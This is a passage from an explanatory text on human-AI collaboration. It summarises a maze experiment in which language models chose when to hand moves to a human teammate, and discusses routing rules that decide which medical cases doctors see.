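In the systems described so far, people build the routing rule separately from the model. A language model can also choose for itself when to involve a person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, studied this in a maze with two playing pieces, one for the model and one for a person. The two form a team, which wins when either piece reaches the exit, and only one piece can move per turn. On each turn, the model has three options:

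- move its own piece
- give the move to the person and recommend a direction, which the person may ignore
- give the move to the person without a recommendation

The model received the whole maze as a written list of connected squares, so this did not test vision. The person saw only the squares near their own piece. Four of the paper's authors played as the humans, for 480 games in total. The researchers varied which piece started closer to the exit but did not state the distances in the instructions, so the model had to work them out.

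| Model | Mazes solved alone | Gave the person the first move: model closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three models that could solve the maze alone mostly involved the person when the person had the better position. Command R, which usually could not solve it alone, showed no such pattern. How often a model hands over to the person is therefore a poor measure of how well it shares the work, much as how often a doctor follows advice is a poor measure of appropriate reliance.

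Using the authors as players matters less for these figures than the small number of mazes, because the model chose the first move before any human had acted. Each percentage comes from 40 games, but the games used only ten mazes, each played once by each author.

No model let the person make the first move without recommending a direction. Over whole games, letting the person move without a recommendation made up at most 3% of a model's choices on average. So when the models let a person move, they still tried to guide the move. This was sensible when their directions were good, since only the model could see the whole maze. Command R also gave recommendations, although fewer than half of the directions it proposed, for either piece, led closer to the exit.

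The experiment cannot show whether models would hold back when the person knows more than they do. In a hospital, the doctor may have examined the patient while the model has only the image. A maze in which the person holds the map would be closer to that situation.

### Who chooses the decision maker

Routing and learning to guide have different priorities. A good router can outperform a rule that gives every case to a person with help, as it did by 2.6 points in the fact-checking experiment. But the router chooses when a person decides, which learning to guide was meant to avoid. A doctor can overrule bad guidance about a case, but not a decision on a case that the router never sent them.

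A defender of routing can reply that people set the rule. In the radiology study, Agarwal and colleagues had to put a price on a missed disease. The classifier decided almost every case when that price was below $100, while radiologists took part in 51% of cases when it was very high. Whoever sets the price, more likely a manager than the radiologist on duty, has more influence over which patients a doctor sees than either the doctor or the classifier does.

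How much doctors could control the router's rule depends on what the router uses. They could read a list of 14 diseases, object to an entry and change it, but they could not do this with thousands of numerical image features. On Collab-CXR, the readable rule was also at least as accurate.

Another option is to let the person choose when to involve the model, but they may choose badly. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* that people usually don't know everything relevant to this choice, so they treat cases that look alike to them the same way. For example, a doctor might ask for help with every enlarged heart, even if the model measures hearts well only on upright X-rays.

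One compromise is to never let the model decide alone, so that the router chooses only whether the doctor gets help. In the invented example with three X-rays, the average error would rise only from 7.3% to 7.7%, because a doctor with help is nearly as accurate as the model on the woman's clear lungs. But every X-ray would still need a doctor, so the hospital would save little time. Sun and colleagues did not test this version.

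Where the law requires a doctor to sign every report, the compromise is the only kind of routing possible. The model's help may then be more useful than the studies of routing suggest. In the fact-checking experiment, help added almost nothing to accuracy when the model decided the cases it was confident about, but it raised accuracy by 3.5 points when people had to decide every case.
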